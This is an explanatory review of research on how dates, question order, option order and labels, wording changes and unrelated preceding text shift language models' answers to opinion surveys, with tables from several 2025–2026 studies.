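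Because GPT-4.1 had to reply in one word, it couldn't ask which year the question meant or show which period it had assumed. When it could write a sentence about Alabama, it usually mentioned segregation or the Jim Crow era, so a reader could see the assumption. GPT-5 sometimes used its one word to point out the problem, with answers such as "Unclear" or "Year?". A survey researcher who records only a letter would miss both the assumed period and any sign that the model found the question unclear.

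One commenter tried the questions on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's app and couldn't reproduce any of the odd answers. The author replied that the app's system prompt contains the current date, whereas the original tests had no system prompt, and that Claude models without one did give odd answers to some of the questions. Another commenter's Claude reply mentioned June 2025, so the model had apparently used the date to work out which June the question meant. Neither comparison was systematic, but the date plausibly explains the difference.

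Why models guess this way is uncertain. The author suggests that much training text is undated, so a model can't learn that "in June" on a web forum means the June just past. But older models learned from undated text too, and GPT-4o gave the odd answers less often than GPT-4.1. A commenter proposed instead that a bare question with a one-word limit looks like a history exam question, where 7 December would usually mean 1941. The commenter quoted reasoning in which GPT-5 treated the question as part of a test with some context missing.

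These questions have right answers once the year is known, but many opinion items also leave the year open. If the prompt gives no date, a model has to assume a period for an item about the government's performance or the past twelve months, and the item's wording may influence which one. For example, an item on whether a communist should be allowed to teach might suggest the 1950s. Leaving out the date therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral condition, and stating one could make the answers to some items easier to interpret.

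### Does a model act on the year it is given?

A model can repeat a stated year correctly without using it consistently, so stating the year may not remove this ambiguity. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of which year a model treats as current. The first is the model's answer when asked directly what year it is. The second is based on the tense of the verb it uses to continue phrases such as "In 1995 there". A model that treats 1995 as past should prefer "was" or "were", and one that treats it as present or future should prefer "is", "are" or "will". The current year implied by the model's grammar is the first year for which it prefers the present or future verbs.

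For 13 models without fine-tuning, the year implied by their verb tenses was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. The researchers also fine-tuned a small open model, OLMo 2 (1B), with the current year in its system prompt, then tested it with system prompts stating each year from 1900 to 2250. When asked the current year, the model gave the stated one for 94.6% of the 351 years, but its verb tenses matched the stated year for only 1.7%. For example, when the prompt stated 1988, the model answered 1988 but used the past tense for years up to 2021.

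Other models varied widely. The table shows the percentage of the 351 stated years that each model matched exactly.

| Model | Year named when asked | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 100.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 100.0 | 53.3 |

Van Adrichem and colleagues trace the difference to separate stages of training. A model learns which tense goes with which year from the text in its first stage of training. It learns to name a definite current year later, during fine-tuning on example conversations. When the researchers moved all the years in those conversations forward or back, the year the model named moved with them. The year implied by its verb tenses moved only for some target years within a few decades of the present, and otherwise stayed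 near 2020.

A researcher who simulates an earlier public might check the prompt by asking the model what year it is. Qwen3.5 (9B) would answer with the stated year every time, although its verb tenses hardly change with it. Verb tense is a narrow measure, and the study included no opinion questions, so a model's opinions could still change with the stated year.

### Stated years and simulated opinion

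The most direct evidence on years and opinions comes from *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026). The researchers took ten measures from the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world many of the same questions since the 1980s. The measures cover subjects such as national pride and the qualities children should learn at home. The researchers asked four recent models to estimate how a country's population would answer, naming only the country in one condition and both the country and the survey year in another. The models wrote out a percentage for each answer option, and the researchers averaged ten estimates per question.

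Daryani and colleagues plotted both the human and the simulated answers on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with physical and economic security to concern with tolerance and self-expression. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. The sample covered 40 countries, each surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023.

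| Model | Distance from latest survey, country named | Distance from latest survey, country and year named | Share of real change reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 0.151 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 0.182 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 0.184 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 0.231 | 68% |

The models' answers were 0.32 to 0.38 units closer to the latest survey when the prompt named the country than when it referred to "a population of adults". Adding the year of that survey changed the average distance by less than 0.01. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test, because a prompt without a year already implies roughly the present. The answers may also have changed without affecting the distance, since a model can move on the map and stay equally far from the target.

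Without a year in the prompt, the models' answers often resembled an older survey more than the latest one. The survey closest to a model's answers was on average 4.5 years older than the latest for Gemini and 7.0 years older for Claude. These figures probably exaggerate the lag. The closest survey can never be newer than the latest, so random errors in a model's position can only push the average towards the past. Earlier work cited by Daryani and colleagues found that models best matched the most recent of three survey waves, at least in five countries whose views the models already reproduced well.

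Naming past years had a larger effect. When Daryani and colleagues named the year of each survey in turn, the models' answers for most countries shifted in broadly the right direction, but too little. The last column of the table gives the median for ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, and every model fell well short of the full change. For the four countries whose values had hardly changed, the models' answers shifted more than the real values had.

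Much of this movement may reflect a general rule that earlier publics were more traditional. Most of the 40 countries had drifted towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get the direction right without any information about a particular country's history. To check this, the researchers shuffled each model's movements between periods, which should have worsened the match with the real survey if the movements reflected when each country had changed. The match became clearly worse for Gemini and only just worse for Claude, while GPT and Qwen showed no significant difference. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, which allow a better test, GPT's movements also matched better in the right order, but Qwen's still didn't.

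The models had even more trouble with the six countries whose values had reversed direction. A reversal counted as reproduced if the model's answers turned sharply at the right survey and moved at least half as far as the country had. Only four of the 24 combinations of country and model met this standard, two of them for Japan. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe made an almost exact reversal at the right time, but moved only 19% as far as the country had.

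The dates in the Vietnamese map benchmark had a much stronger effect. Its questions have a recorded answer for each date, and a model may know both the old map and the new one. A country's average opinion in 2005 is harder to look up, and a model that lacks the figure may instead adjust its estimate of current opinion.

Putting a year in the prompt is therefore not enough to reproduce that year's opinions. The latest survey year made little difference, which is somewhat reassuring for an evaluator who wants a model's own present-day views, but the results were estimates of other people's answers, averaged over whole countries. Percentages written by a model may also vary less than single answers. Daryani and colleagues cite a correlation above 0.96 between such percentages under different wordings of the prompt.

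### Holidays

No controlled study appears to have tested holidays, or calendar dates in general, on a broad set of opinion items. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested one question associated with Christmas. They asked models whether Santa Claus is real and varied the age of the person asking. GPT-4o said yes at every age, Claude said no from about age six, and Gemini said no only from the teenage years. On a related topic, answers also varied with the language of the question. GPT-4o told French speakers that a person should listen to their parents until age 20, but told Spanish speakers until age 10.

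The asker's age is relevant here rather than incidental, because adults also answer this question differently for a four-year-old and a forty-year-old colleague. But its effect suggests how a holiday could change answers. In the training text, a question about Santa might be more likely to come from a child, or a parent playing along, when it is dated 24 December, and a model's answer could shift accordingly. The Santa question is a poor guide to whether the date would also shift answers about immigration or taxes, because it has a right answer that adults knowingly withhold from children.

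Research on how weather affects people's survey answers is a reason to be cautious about small experiments. Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, found that people telephoned on sunny days reported more satisfaction with their lives than people telephoned on rainy days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first drew attention to the weather, apparently because people then stopped treating their mood as evidence about their lives. Later tests with far larger samples found a small effect or none. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction among more than a million Americans.

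The proposed cause also differs. Schwarz and Clore thought the weather affected people's answers through their moods, whereas a date can affect a language model only as text. Finding an effect in people, or failing to find one, therefore doesn't establish whether models show one.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

A holiday study would need ordinary dates to compare with each holiday. For Christmas, a researcher could take 25 December in several years and match each with other December dates that fall on the same day of the week and have the same number of tokens. With 40 ordinary dates, a holiday that had no special effect would still have the highest of the 41 scores about one time in 41. The ordinary dates would show how much scores vary from date to date without a holiday. Lynch compared one May prompt with one December prompt, which could not show this variation.

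The questionnaire would need items related to the holiday, such as the importance of religion or of giving to charity, and unrelated items, such as speed limits. Suppose the average probability of a pro-religious answer is 52% on ordinary dates and 58% on 25 December, while the average probability of the first option on unrelated items rises from 49% to 50%. Subtracting the 1-point change from the 6-point change leaves 5 points that the researcher could attribute to the meaning of the holiday. If instead both sets of items shift by similar amounts in no consistent direction, the date is acting as an arbitrary disturbance.

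Changing how the prompt writes the date would help to confirm the cause. "25 December" and "12/25" have the same meaning but different tokens, so an effect that depends on meaning should appear with both. Adding "Christmas Day" would show whether naming the holiday changes a model's answers when the date alone does not. Repeating the test with other holidays, for example by pairing Independence Day with questions about national pride, would show whether the result is specific to Christmas.

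Persona prompts allow another check, because most Christians in Russia celebrate Christmas on 7 January. That date should shift answers to the religious items more than 25 December does when the model answers as a Russian, and less when it answers as an American. The researcher would have to report results from these personas separately from a survey of the model's own views, in which the holiday is incidental.

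## The order of questions and of answer options

Every questionnaire has to put its questions and their answer options in some order, whereas an evaluator can leave the date out of a prompt. Pollsters have measured the effects of question order and option order in people for decades, so the models' results can be compared with human ones. Nearly all of the research on order uses opinion questions, unlike the tests on dates.

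### Order effects in people

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described many experiments on question order in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. In one of the best known, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters to the United States if the interviewer had first asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters. Most people wanted access for American reporters, and after saying so, they found it harder to refuse communist reporters the same access.

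Survey researchers call an order effect assimilation when it moves the later answer towards the earlier one, and contrast when it moves the later answer away. Someone who has just called a party leader honest may extend that judgment to her deputy (assimilation) or find the deputy less honest by comparison (contrast).

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a Gallup poll from September 1997 as an example. Half of the respondents said whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then answered the same question about his vice-president, Al Gore. The other half answered about Gore first. The table shows the percentage who said yes.

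| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50 | 57 |
| Gore | 68 | 60 |

This is assimilation, because each man's rating moved towards the other's. The gap between the ratings was 18 points when each man was asked about first and 3 points when each was asked about second.

### The QQ equality

Order effects in people follow a less obvious rule. The share of respondents who answer both questions alike, with two yeses or two noes, is about the same in either order:

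P(yes, yes) + P(no, no) with A first = P(yes, yes) + P(no, no) with B first

Under the QQ ("quantum question") equality, the share of respondents who give the same answer to two yes-or-no questions is the same whichever question comes first. In the Clinton–Gore poll, that share was 77.9% in one order and 77.5% in the other, although the yes shares for the two questions moved by 7 and 8 points. Checking the equality requires each respondent's pair of answers, because the yes shares don't show how often the two answers match.

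The psychologists Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. In the model, answering one question changes the state that determines the next answer. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, and Wang, Busemeyer and two colleagues later found that it held closely in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys.

Kang proves that a simple form of repetition also satisfies the equality exactly, so data that satisfy it don't have to come from a quantum process. Suppose 40% of respondents repeat their first answer and the rest answer the second question as if nobody had asked the first. Clinton's rating after Gore would be 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 50, or 57.2%, and Gore's after Clinton would be 60.8%, both within a point of the poll. The share giving the same answer about both men would be 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.50 × 0.68 + 0.50 ×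 0.32), or 70%, in either order.

Repetition does not fully explain the human results. It predicts that 70% of respondents would answer both questions alike, but the poll found about 78%. It also implies that order effects grow with the gap between the two questions' ratings, but the correlation between effect and gap in the human data was only 0.04.

A violation of the equality rules out the standard quantum model but doesn't identify the cause. One possible cause is that respondents repeat a yes more often than a no. If they repeated 50% of yeses and 30% of noes, the 18-point gap between Clinton and Gore would make the share of respondents who give the same answer to both questions differ by 0.2 × 18, or 3.6 points, between the two orders.

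### Testing the equality on a language model

In July 2026, Kang applied the equality to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Ten of the 18 question pairs came from past surveys. Kang made three more by changing the names in such pairs, for example to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model had memorised the originals. The other five were new.

For each pair, Kang asked the first question and recorded the probabilities the model gave the two answers. He then put each possible answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, asked the second question and recorded the probabilities again. If the model gave yes a probability of 90% on the first question and 80% on the second after a yes, the probability of two yeses was 72%. Kang repeated the procedure with the questions reversed and, for the 13 pairs with lettered options, with the letters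 swapped. He counted the equality as satisfied if the two orders differed by no more than 2 percentage points.

Five pairs satisfied the equality and 13 violated it, but neither result gives much information about how the model answers. On 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one option more than 99% of the probability in over half of the measurements. If a model is completely certain of every answer, the equality either holds exactly or fails completely, depending on which answers change with the order.

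| Answers with A first | Answers with B first | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| A no, B no | A no, B no | holds, with no order effect |
| A yes, B yes | A no, B no | holds, although both answers changed |
| A yes, B no | A yes, B yes | fails |

Kang's results include approximate cases of all three. On two questions about affirmative action, one for racial minorities and one for women, the order changed the answers by less than a point in total, so the equality held trivially. On another pair, the model assigned a near-certain probability to two noes in one order but a 39% probability to two yeses in the other. The equality still held because the two answers continued to match each other.

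One of the new question pairs asked whether each of two equally qualified job candidates should get an interview. One had a two-year gap in employment, and the other had changed jobs five times in six years. The probability of yes for the frequent job-changer was 56 points lower when that question came second, while the answer about the other candidate hardly changed. The two answers differed more often in that order. This is a contrast effect, although Kang had classed the pair as one where people would try to be consistent.

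The letters assigned to the answers mattered as much as the order of the questions. Reversing the Blair and Brown questions moved the two yes shares by a total of 156 percentage points, out of a possible 200, when A stood for yes, but by 5 points when B stood for yes. A researcher who used only one set of letters would have found either a huge order effect for this pair or almost none.

For the eight pairs whose original survey year is known, Kang also told the model to answer as an average American adult in that year. Its answers were still near-certain for seven of the pairs, though some of the answers changed.

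So context changed these answers even when the model was highly certain. In one of the new pairs, the order moved the yes share by 99 points, which requires a shift of more than 10 logits. But the audit covers only one small model, and later work suggests that this model reacts unusually to its own earlier answers.

### One conversation or a fresh one for each item

Question order can affect a model's answers only if the model gets more than one question in the same conversation. When an evaluator starts a new conversation for each question, as OpinionQA does, the answer depends only on that question and the system prompt. If the evaluator asks all the questions in one conversation, the prompt for each later question also contains the earlier questions and the model's answers to them.

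Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes order effects, but it also removes any connection between the answers. Suppose a model answers yes 60% of the time to each of two questions that mean nearly the same thing. If the answers come from separate conversations, they will contradict each other in 48% of simulated interviews. A researcher who wants to know how opinions correlate in a population may have a reason to keep the questions in one conversation, or to put enough detail in the persona prompt to connect the answers.

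The effect of an earlier answer on a later one varies greatly by model. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. For each of 120 subjects, such as chess, foods and occupations, he wrote six yes/no questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" He inserted either yes or no as the model's answer to one question, so that the two conversations differed by only one token, and measured the change in its answer to another question.

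The table gives results for eight of the models, which Armstrong told to answer as a random adult taking an opinion survey. The first column shows the average change in the probability of yes, in percentage points. The second column shows the percentage of question pairs in which a yes to the first question made a yes to the second more likely.

| Model | Average change | Pairs moved the same way |
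|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 71 | 100 |
| Mistral (7B), before instruction tuning | 15 | 93 |
| Mistral (7B), after instruction tuning | 9 | 48 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 7 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 6 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 12 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 | 12 |

Only the smallest Qwen3 model simply repeated its earlier answer. In most of the others, a yes to one question made a yes more likely on some later questions and less likely on others. Some of this may be reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport might well deny that it is mainly a hobby. But logical links between the questions can't explain the result for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model in Kang's audit. When Armstrong replaced the survey instruction with one for a helpful assistant, the share of pairs that moved the same way rose from 12% to 81%, although the questions hadn't changed.

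In a similar comparison of the two system prompts in five other models, Armstrong found that largely the same internal components passed the earlier answer on to the later one under both prompts. Order effects in the model Kang chose may therefore depend on the system prompt more than in most models.

The effect seems systematic. Armstrong found that each model represents its yes or no along a single direction in its internal activations, shared across topics. Removing that direction eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model, while removing a random direction usually left it almost intact. In a few models, removing the yes-or-no direction also changed many answers to questions asked on their own, so it seems to carry part of a general tendency to say yes or no.

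Kang's finding of near-certain answers extends to other models. Armstrong found that, across the 19 instruction-tuned models, the answer to the second question had a probability of at least 99% in about two-thirds of the test pairs when that question was asked alone. The test pairs were short yes/no questions with inserted answers, so results might differ for longer scales or for answers that a model chose itself.

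An evaluator can also put the whole questionnaire in one prompt. This saves money, but every question then comes before the first answer, so later items can affect earlier ones as well. Seeing many items together may also help a model recognise what kind of test it is taking. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models that are now old. Every model's answers described a more socially desirable personality when the prompt contained ten questions instead of one.

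*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) suggests that question order matters more for individual items than for overall conclusions. It used Google's Gemini to simulate respondents to a Korean survey of media use, with all the questions in a single prompt. Randomising the order of the questions reduced the average error against the real survey from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points and raised average scores on the five-point items by 0.05 to 0.30. The simulated respondents still overestimated the use of generative AI and underestimated that of streaming services. The fixed order produced an especially low figure for watching short videos, possibly because that question came right after two about streaming and YouTube. In random order the figure was 60.1%, still below the 69.8% in the real survey.

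### An experiment on affordable housing

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested question order using an American survey experiment, which let them compare models with people. In the experiment, 843 people rated their support for affordable housing an eighth of a mile and two miles from home, on a scale from 1 to 4. Support was lower for the nearby project, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters. The researchers then ran the survey on eight open models, with persona prompts that stated a party and whether the person rented or owned.

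Qwen 2.5 (14B) came closest to the human figure, with a difference of 0.242 points between owners and renters, and was the only model that met the researchers' criterion for a match. But the survey asked half of the simulated respondents about the nearby project first and half about the distant one first, and the reported shift between the two orders was 0.367 points. Since the halves were the same size, the difference was about 0.06 when the nearby project came first and 0.43 when the distant one did. The human figure lies between the two, so the close match came from averaging two results that were each further from it.

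Averaging across question orders also hid an order effect in the smaller Qwen 2.5 (7B). Its average support for the nearby and distant projects differed by only 0.03 points, but question order shifted this difference by 0.90 points. Support was nearly half a point higher for the nearby project in one order, and higher for the distant project by almost as much in the other.

In the human sample, order changed the difference between owners and renters by only 0.036 points, with an uncertainty of about 0.2 points either way, so the change could easily be chance. The shift for Qwen 2.5 (14B) is outside that range, but Cai and colleagues didn't test directly whether the models were more sensitive to order than people. A formal comparison would also have to account for the uncertainty in the model's figure.

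The researchers also varied what came before the housing questions, using Qwen 2.5 (14B) and Mistral (7B). The housing questions came first, after a block of ten questions from the start of the original survey, after a block with eight true-or-false questions on affordable housing, or after both blocks. The models received no feedback on their true-or-false answers.

With both blocks, Qwen's support for the nearby project dropped by 0.289 points less than with neither. The whole drop in the main experiment was 0.644 points. The blocks' combined effect was 0.461 points smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which was therefore about 0.75 points. A researcher who tested each block separately and added the effects would have greatly overestimated the effect of including both. The difference between owners and renters showed no clear change.

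Mistral produced complete answers in only 171 of 720 sessions. Of the 180 matched sets, 29 had answers under all four conditions, and all 29 came from personas described as Democrats. The researchers therefore couldn't estimate the effect on the whole simulated public. If they had dropped the incomplete sessions, they would have reported a result about Democrats as if it applied to everyone.

The block of ten questions came from the original survey, so a researcher who wants to reproduce the human results should include it. In a study of a model's own views on housing, the same block would be incidental context.

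### The order and labels of answer options

People choosing from a list often favor options near the start, a bias called primacy, or near the end, a bias called recency. Primacy is typical when people read the options themselves, and recency when an interviewer reads them aloud, probably because the last options are freshest in memory. A language model can have either bias, and it can also prefer a particular label, such as the letter A, wherever it appears.

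In 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner examined both problems in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They asked dozens of models American census questions and found that preferences for certain letters and positions explained much of the difference between the models' answers. When they randomised the order of the options, the answers were spread almost evenly and bore little resemblance to those of any human population. Those models are now outdated, and many were not trained to follow instructions. Kang and Armstrong found almost the opposite problem, with models giving near-certain answers.

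*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports a broader test of nine somewhat newer models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 (70B). The test used 62 questions from the World Values Survey, both in their original form and with ten kinds of change. Asking each version 25 times gave 167,400 simulated interviews.

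All nine models showed a recency effect: they chose the option at the top of the list more often when the order was reversed and it moved to the bottom. Llama 3.1 (8B) had the largest increase, 2,027%, which means it chose the option about 21 times as often. The other models' increases ranged from 5% to less than 200%.

That extreme figure needs care because the reversal also moved "Don't know" from the bottom of the list to the top. Llama 3.1 (8B) often failed to give a substantive answer in more than 30% of interviews, so some of its new choices may have replaced "Don't know" rather than an answer from the opposite end of the scale. This would still be a recency effect, but it would change how often the model gave an opinion as well as which opinion it gave.

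The researchers later enlarged the study to 18 models and 334,800 interviews and, according to Kang, found a consistent recency bias in almost all the models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also measured a large effect in Phi-3-mini. Reversing the response scale changed the model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly one step on a five-point scale. The paper suggests that the model's small size, about 3.5 billion parameters, may be one reason. Persona prompts and additional training on particular groups' opinions made no systematic difference, so the bias probably came from the underlying model.

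There is less evidence on current commercial models, but it is more encouraging. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested recent models on moral judgments and arithmetic problems rather than survey items, and mostly found small effects of option order and labels. GPT-5 mini was the exception, with changes of up to 23.3 percentage points when it had to answer yes or no. So an evaluator can't assume that a recent model is free of the bias, even if most other recent models are.

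### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases

Small changes in wording are a useful comparison because they show how much answers move when the meaning stays the same. *The Generation Gap* (2024) reported that eight versions of a prompt gave inconsistent answers on 56.3% of 249 questions from the World Values Survey. Most of the inconsistencies were small, however. On 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or the options next to it.

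Rupprecht and colleagues separately tested the effects of typos, of replacing five words with synonyms, and of paraphrasing the whole question. In most models, paraphrasing changed the answers more than synonyms did. Replacing a letter with a different one changed them more than swapping two letters within a word, perhaps because swapped letters are a more common mistake in the text that models learn from. Combining a paraphrase with reversing the order of the answer options had the strongest effect in eight of the nine models.

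Changing the set of options had less uniform effects. When the researchers removed "Don't know", some smaller models' answers shifted towards the middle of the scale, as those of people without a firm opinion sometimes do, but the largest models' answers hardly changed. When the researchers offered a middle option, the larger models' answers shifted towards it on every length of scale.

The researchers measured stability by counting the questions on which the distribution of 25 answers stayed exactly the same after a change. When they reversed the options, the distribution stayed the same on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama 3.3 (70B) and none for Llama 3.2 (1B). They concluded that larger models are generally more robust, although Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 68%.

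This measure exaggerates the effect of the changes for any model whose answers vary between runs. If a model has a 90% probability of choosing one of two options, two sets of 25 answers to the same prompt would contain the same number of each option only about 19% of the time. Smaller models gave more varied answers to repeated prompts, so part of their apparent sensitivity is sampling variation. Running the original prompt a second time and comparing the two sets of answers would have shown how much.

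### Do models' response biases resemble people's?

A 2024 comparison of nine models, including the Llama 2 family and commercial models from OpenAI, found little evidence that models have the same biases as people when answering surveys. It tested five changes in wording that are known to bias people's answers and three, such as typos, that are known not to. Every model differed from people in some way, for example by shifting its answers in the opposite direction or by reacting to changes that people ignore. If models did have the same biases as people, researchers could use them to test a draft questionnaire before paying for a real survey.

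In the same comparison, models were unlikely to show a significant change when they were more uncertain about their answers. Uncertain answers changed most often in the date experiments, but the two results don't necessarily conflict because they come from different measures. A date experiment with greedy decoding counts every answer that switches, while a significance test detects consistent shifts, which are harder to find when the answers already vary a lot.

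Small changes in a prompt affect people too. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same text classification tasks with the same variations in the instructions. Both became less consistent when the set of labels or their format changed. Typos and a reversed order of labels affected people less than they affected models. The study used classification tasks rather than opinion questions, but its results fit those from surveys, where models also reacted to typos and reversed options.

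Recency bias is the order effect in which models most resemble people, but the resemblance is only partial. Models receive the options as text, yet they tend to prefer later options, as people do when they hear a list. People who read a list tend to prefer options near the top. The cause of the bias is probably different in models, because a model can refer to every option when it answers and doesn't need to remember them. A change that reduces recency bias in people, such as a shorter list, may therefore not work for the same reason in a model.

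The difference between people and models is even larger for question order. In an example that survey researchers regard as a clear order effect, Clinton's and Gore's ratings moved by 7 and 8 points. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 often showed either no change or a nearly complete reversal. Some people in a population are firmly decided and others are not, so a new order changes only some of their answers. A single model that is almost certain of each answer has no such mixture, so its share of yes answers can jump from almost none to almost all, or the reverse.

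## Unrelated text before the question

In ordinary use, people often ask a model for its opinion after unrelated text, such as a pasted article or a conversation about chess. Unlike an earlier survey question, this text doesn't prompt the model to state an opinion that its later answer could match or contradict. The main studies of such text all used questions about opinions or values.

### The Political Compass experiment

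D'Avenia and Basile (2025) ran the most direct test in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "All authority should be questioned." Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The test converts the answers into two scores from −10 to 10, an economic score that runs from left to right and a social score that runs from libertarian to authoritarian.

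Each prompt started with the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, followed by one statement and a request for an opinion on it. Six articles described everyday objects, six described genres of music, and six described US presidents, from George H. W. Bush to Joe Biden. The articles on presidents tested how far political text would move the scores. The model answered in free text, with settings that amount to greedy decoding.

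D'Avenia and Basile asked for the model's opinion in ten ways, for example by having it answer as a podcast guest or write a blog post, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single wording. They combined each wording with four ways of pressing the model to take a clear position. This gave 40 completed questionnaires of 62 statements for each paragraph, or 2,480 answers. They compared each questionnaire's scores with those from the same prompts without a paragraph.

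A second model, Mistral (7B), classified each answer by how strongly it agreed with the statement. One researcher also classified 200 answers by hand and chose the same label as Mistral for 91% of them, or 95.5% when ignoring the word "strongly".

The main results come from an altered version of Llama 3.1 (8B). The original took no clear position in about 35% of its answers, which made its questionnaires hard to compare because each lacked clear answers to different statements. The altered version lacks an internal direction that triggers refusals, and only about 5% of its answers were unclear. The researchers also tested the original Llama, the original Mistral (7B) and an altered version of Mistral.

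### Objects, music and presidents

The table shows the average shift each paragraph caused, in points. Positive numbers are shifts to the right or towards authoritarian positions. An asterisk marks shifts that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 18 paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Altered Llama, economic | Altered Llama, social | Original Llama, economic | Original Mistral, economic |
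|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.19* | 0.33 | 1.88* | −0.20 |
| Bottle | 1.07* | 0.35 | 1.56* | −0.02 |
| Cup | 1.02* | 0.40 | 1.33* | −0.31 |
| Plate | 0.91* | 0.42 | 0.83 | −0.58 |
| Sink | 0.68 | 0.97* | 1.74* | 0.26 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.27 | 1.17* | −0.31 |
| Classical | 1.01* | 0.79* | 0.59 | −0.48 |
| Heavy metal | 0.77* | 0.47 | 1.07* | −0.48 |
| Gospel | 0.58 | 1.46* | 1.57* | −0.81* |
| Reggae | −0.16 | −0.24 | 0.29 | −1.27* |
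| Hip-hop | −0.07 | −0.32 | 0.62 | −1.15* |
| Jazz | 0.07 | −0.17 | 1.07* | −0.53 |
| Trump | 5.25* | 3.01* | 3.72* | 2.32* |
| George W. Bush | 2.39* | 1.89* | 3.67* | 1.86* |
| George H. W. Bush | 1.96* | 2.00* | 3.98* | 1.41* |
| Obama | −1.58* | −0.57* | 0.26 | −0.20 |
| Biden | −1.30* | −0.33 | 1.63* | −0.46 |
| Clinton | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.97* | 0.13 |

The paragraphs on tables, bottles, cups and plates moved the altered Llama's economic score about one point to the right. Only the sink paragraph significantly moved its social score. None of the objects had a significant effect on either version of Mistral, so irrelevant text doesn't shift every language model to the right.

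One point is 5% of the axis. For comparison, D'Avenia and Basile note that the test's website placed Donald Trump about one point to the right of Hillary Clinton in 2016. The wording of the question mattered about as much as the objects did. In the altered Llama, the standard deviation of the economic score across the ten wordings was about 0.8 points. An auditor can average over wordings, but this doesn't remove the effect of a paragraph that comes before every question, because the paragraph shifts the average.

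When measured with a single wording and instruction, the effect of an object paragraph on the altered Llama's economic score also varied widely, from about two points to the left to four points to the right. An auditor who used only one prompt might therefore have found a large shift in either direction.

D'Avenia and Basile regard only the objects as fully irrelevant, because some genres have ties to particular communities. Gospel music, for example, is associated with Christianity, and the gospel paragraph moved the altered Llama's social score towards authoritarian positions under all 40 combinations of wording and instruction. The reggae and hip-hop paragraphs moved Mistral's economic score more than a point to the left. But such associations don't reliably predict the direction of a shift, since the gospel paragraph moved the original Llama to the right on economic questions and Mistral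 to the left.

The original Llama's results suggest that part of the effect may have nothing to do with a paragraph's subject. All 18 paragraphs moved its economic score to the right, and Biden's moved it about as far as the sink paragraph did. The meaning of a Democratic president's biography is unlikely to have caused a shift to the right. Adding any paragraph may have shifted the score by changing which statements the model declined to answer, and therefore which answers counted. The researchers warn that the high rate of refusals makes these results unreliable.

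If adding any text has a general effect, which paragraphs seem biased depends on the baseline. Compared with no paragraph, the paragraph about jazz hardly moved the altered Llama's economic score. The paragraphs about the six objects moved it 0.9 points to the right on average, so compared with them, the jazz paragraph moved it 0.8 points to the left. A baseline of several neutral paragraphs would help separate the effect of a subject from the effect of adding any text.

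### How the paragraph turns up in the answers

The altered Llama often answered without mentioning the object, but sometimes used it as an analogy. In a blog post on economic globalisation, it wrote that a sink is designed to serve a purpose, so economic systems should put human well-being first. In a few cases it answered as if it were the object. When asked whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral, it replied, "As a sink (or basin, for our UK friends), I don't have personal beliefs".

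Most answers that followed a paragraph about music mentioned music. As a podcast guest, the model introduced itself as a metalhead and compared a free market to a heavy metal band, which needs more than one member. After the reggae paragraph, it connected globalisation with Jamaica's social and economic struggles. After the paragraph on Trump, it imitated his voice, beginning its answer with "Folks, let me tell you".

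The wordings probably encouraged this, because a podcast guest or a blogger needs an identity, and the paragraph was the only material in the prompt that the model could use to invent one. A plain questionnaire item with lettered options gives a model less room to invent a speaker.

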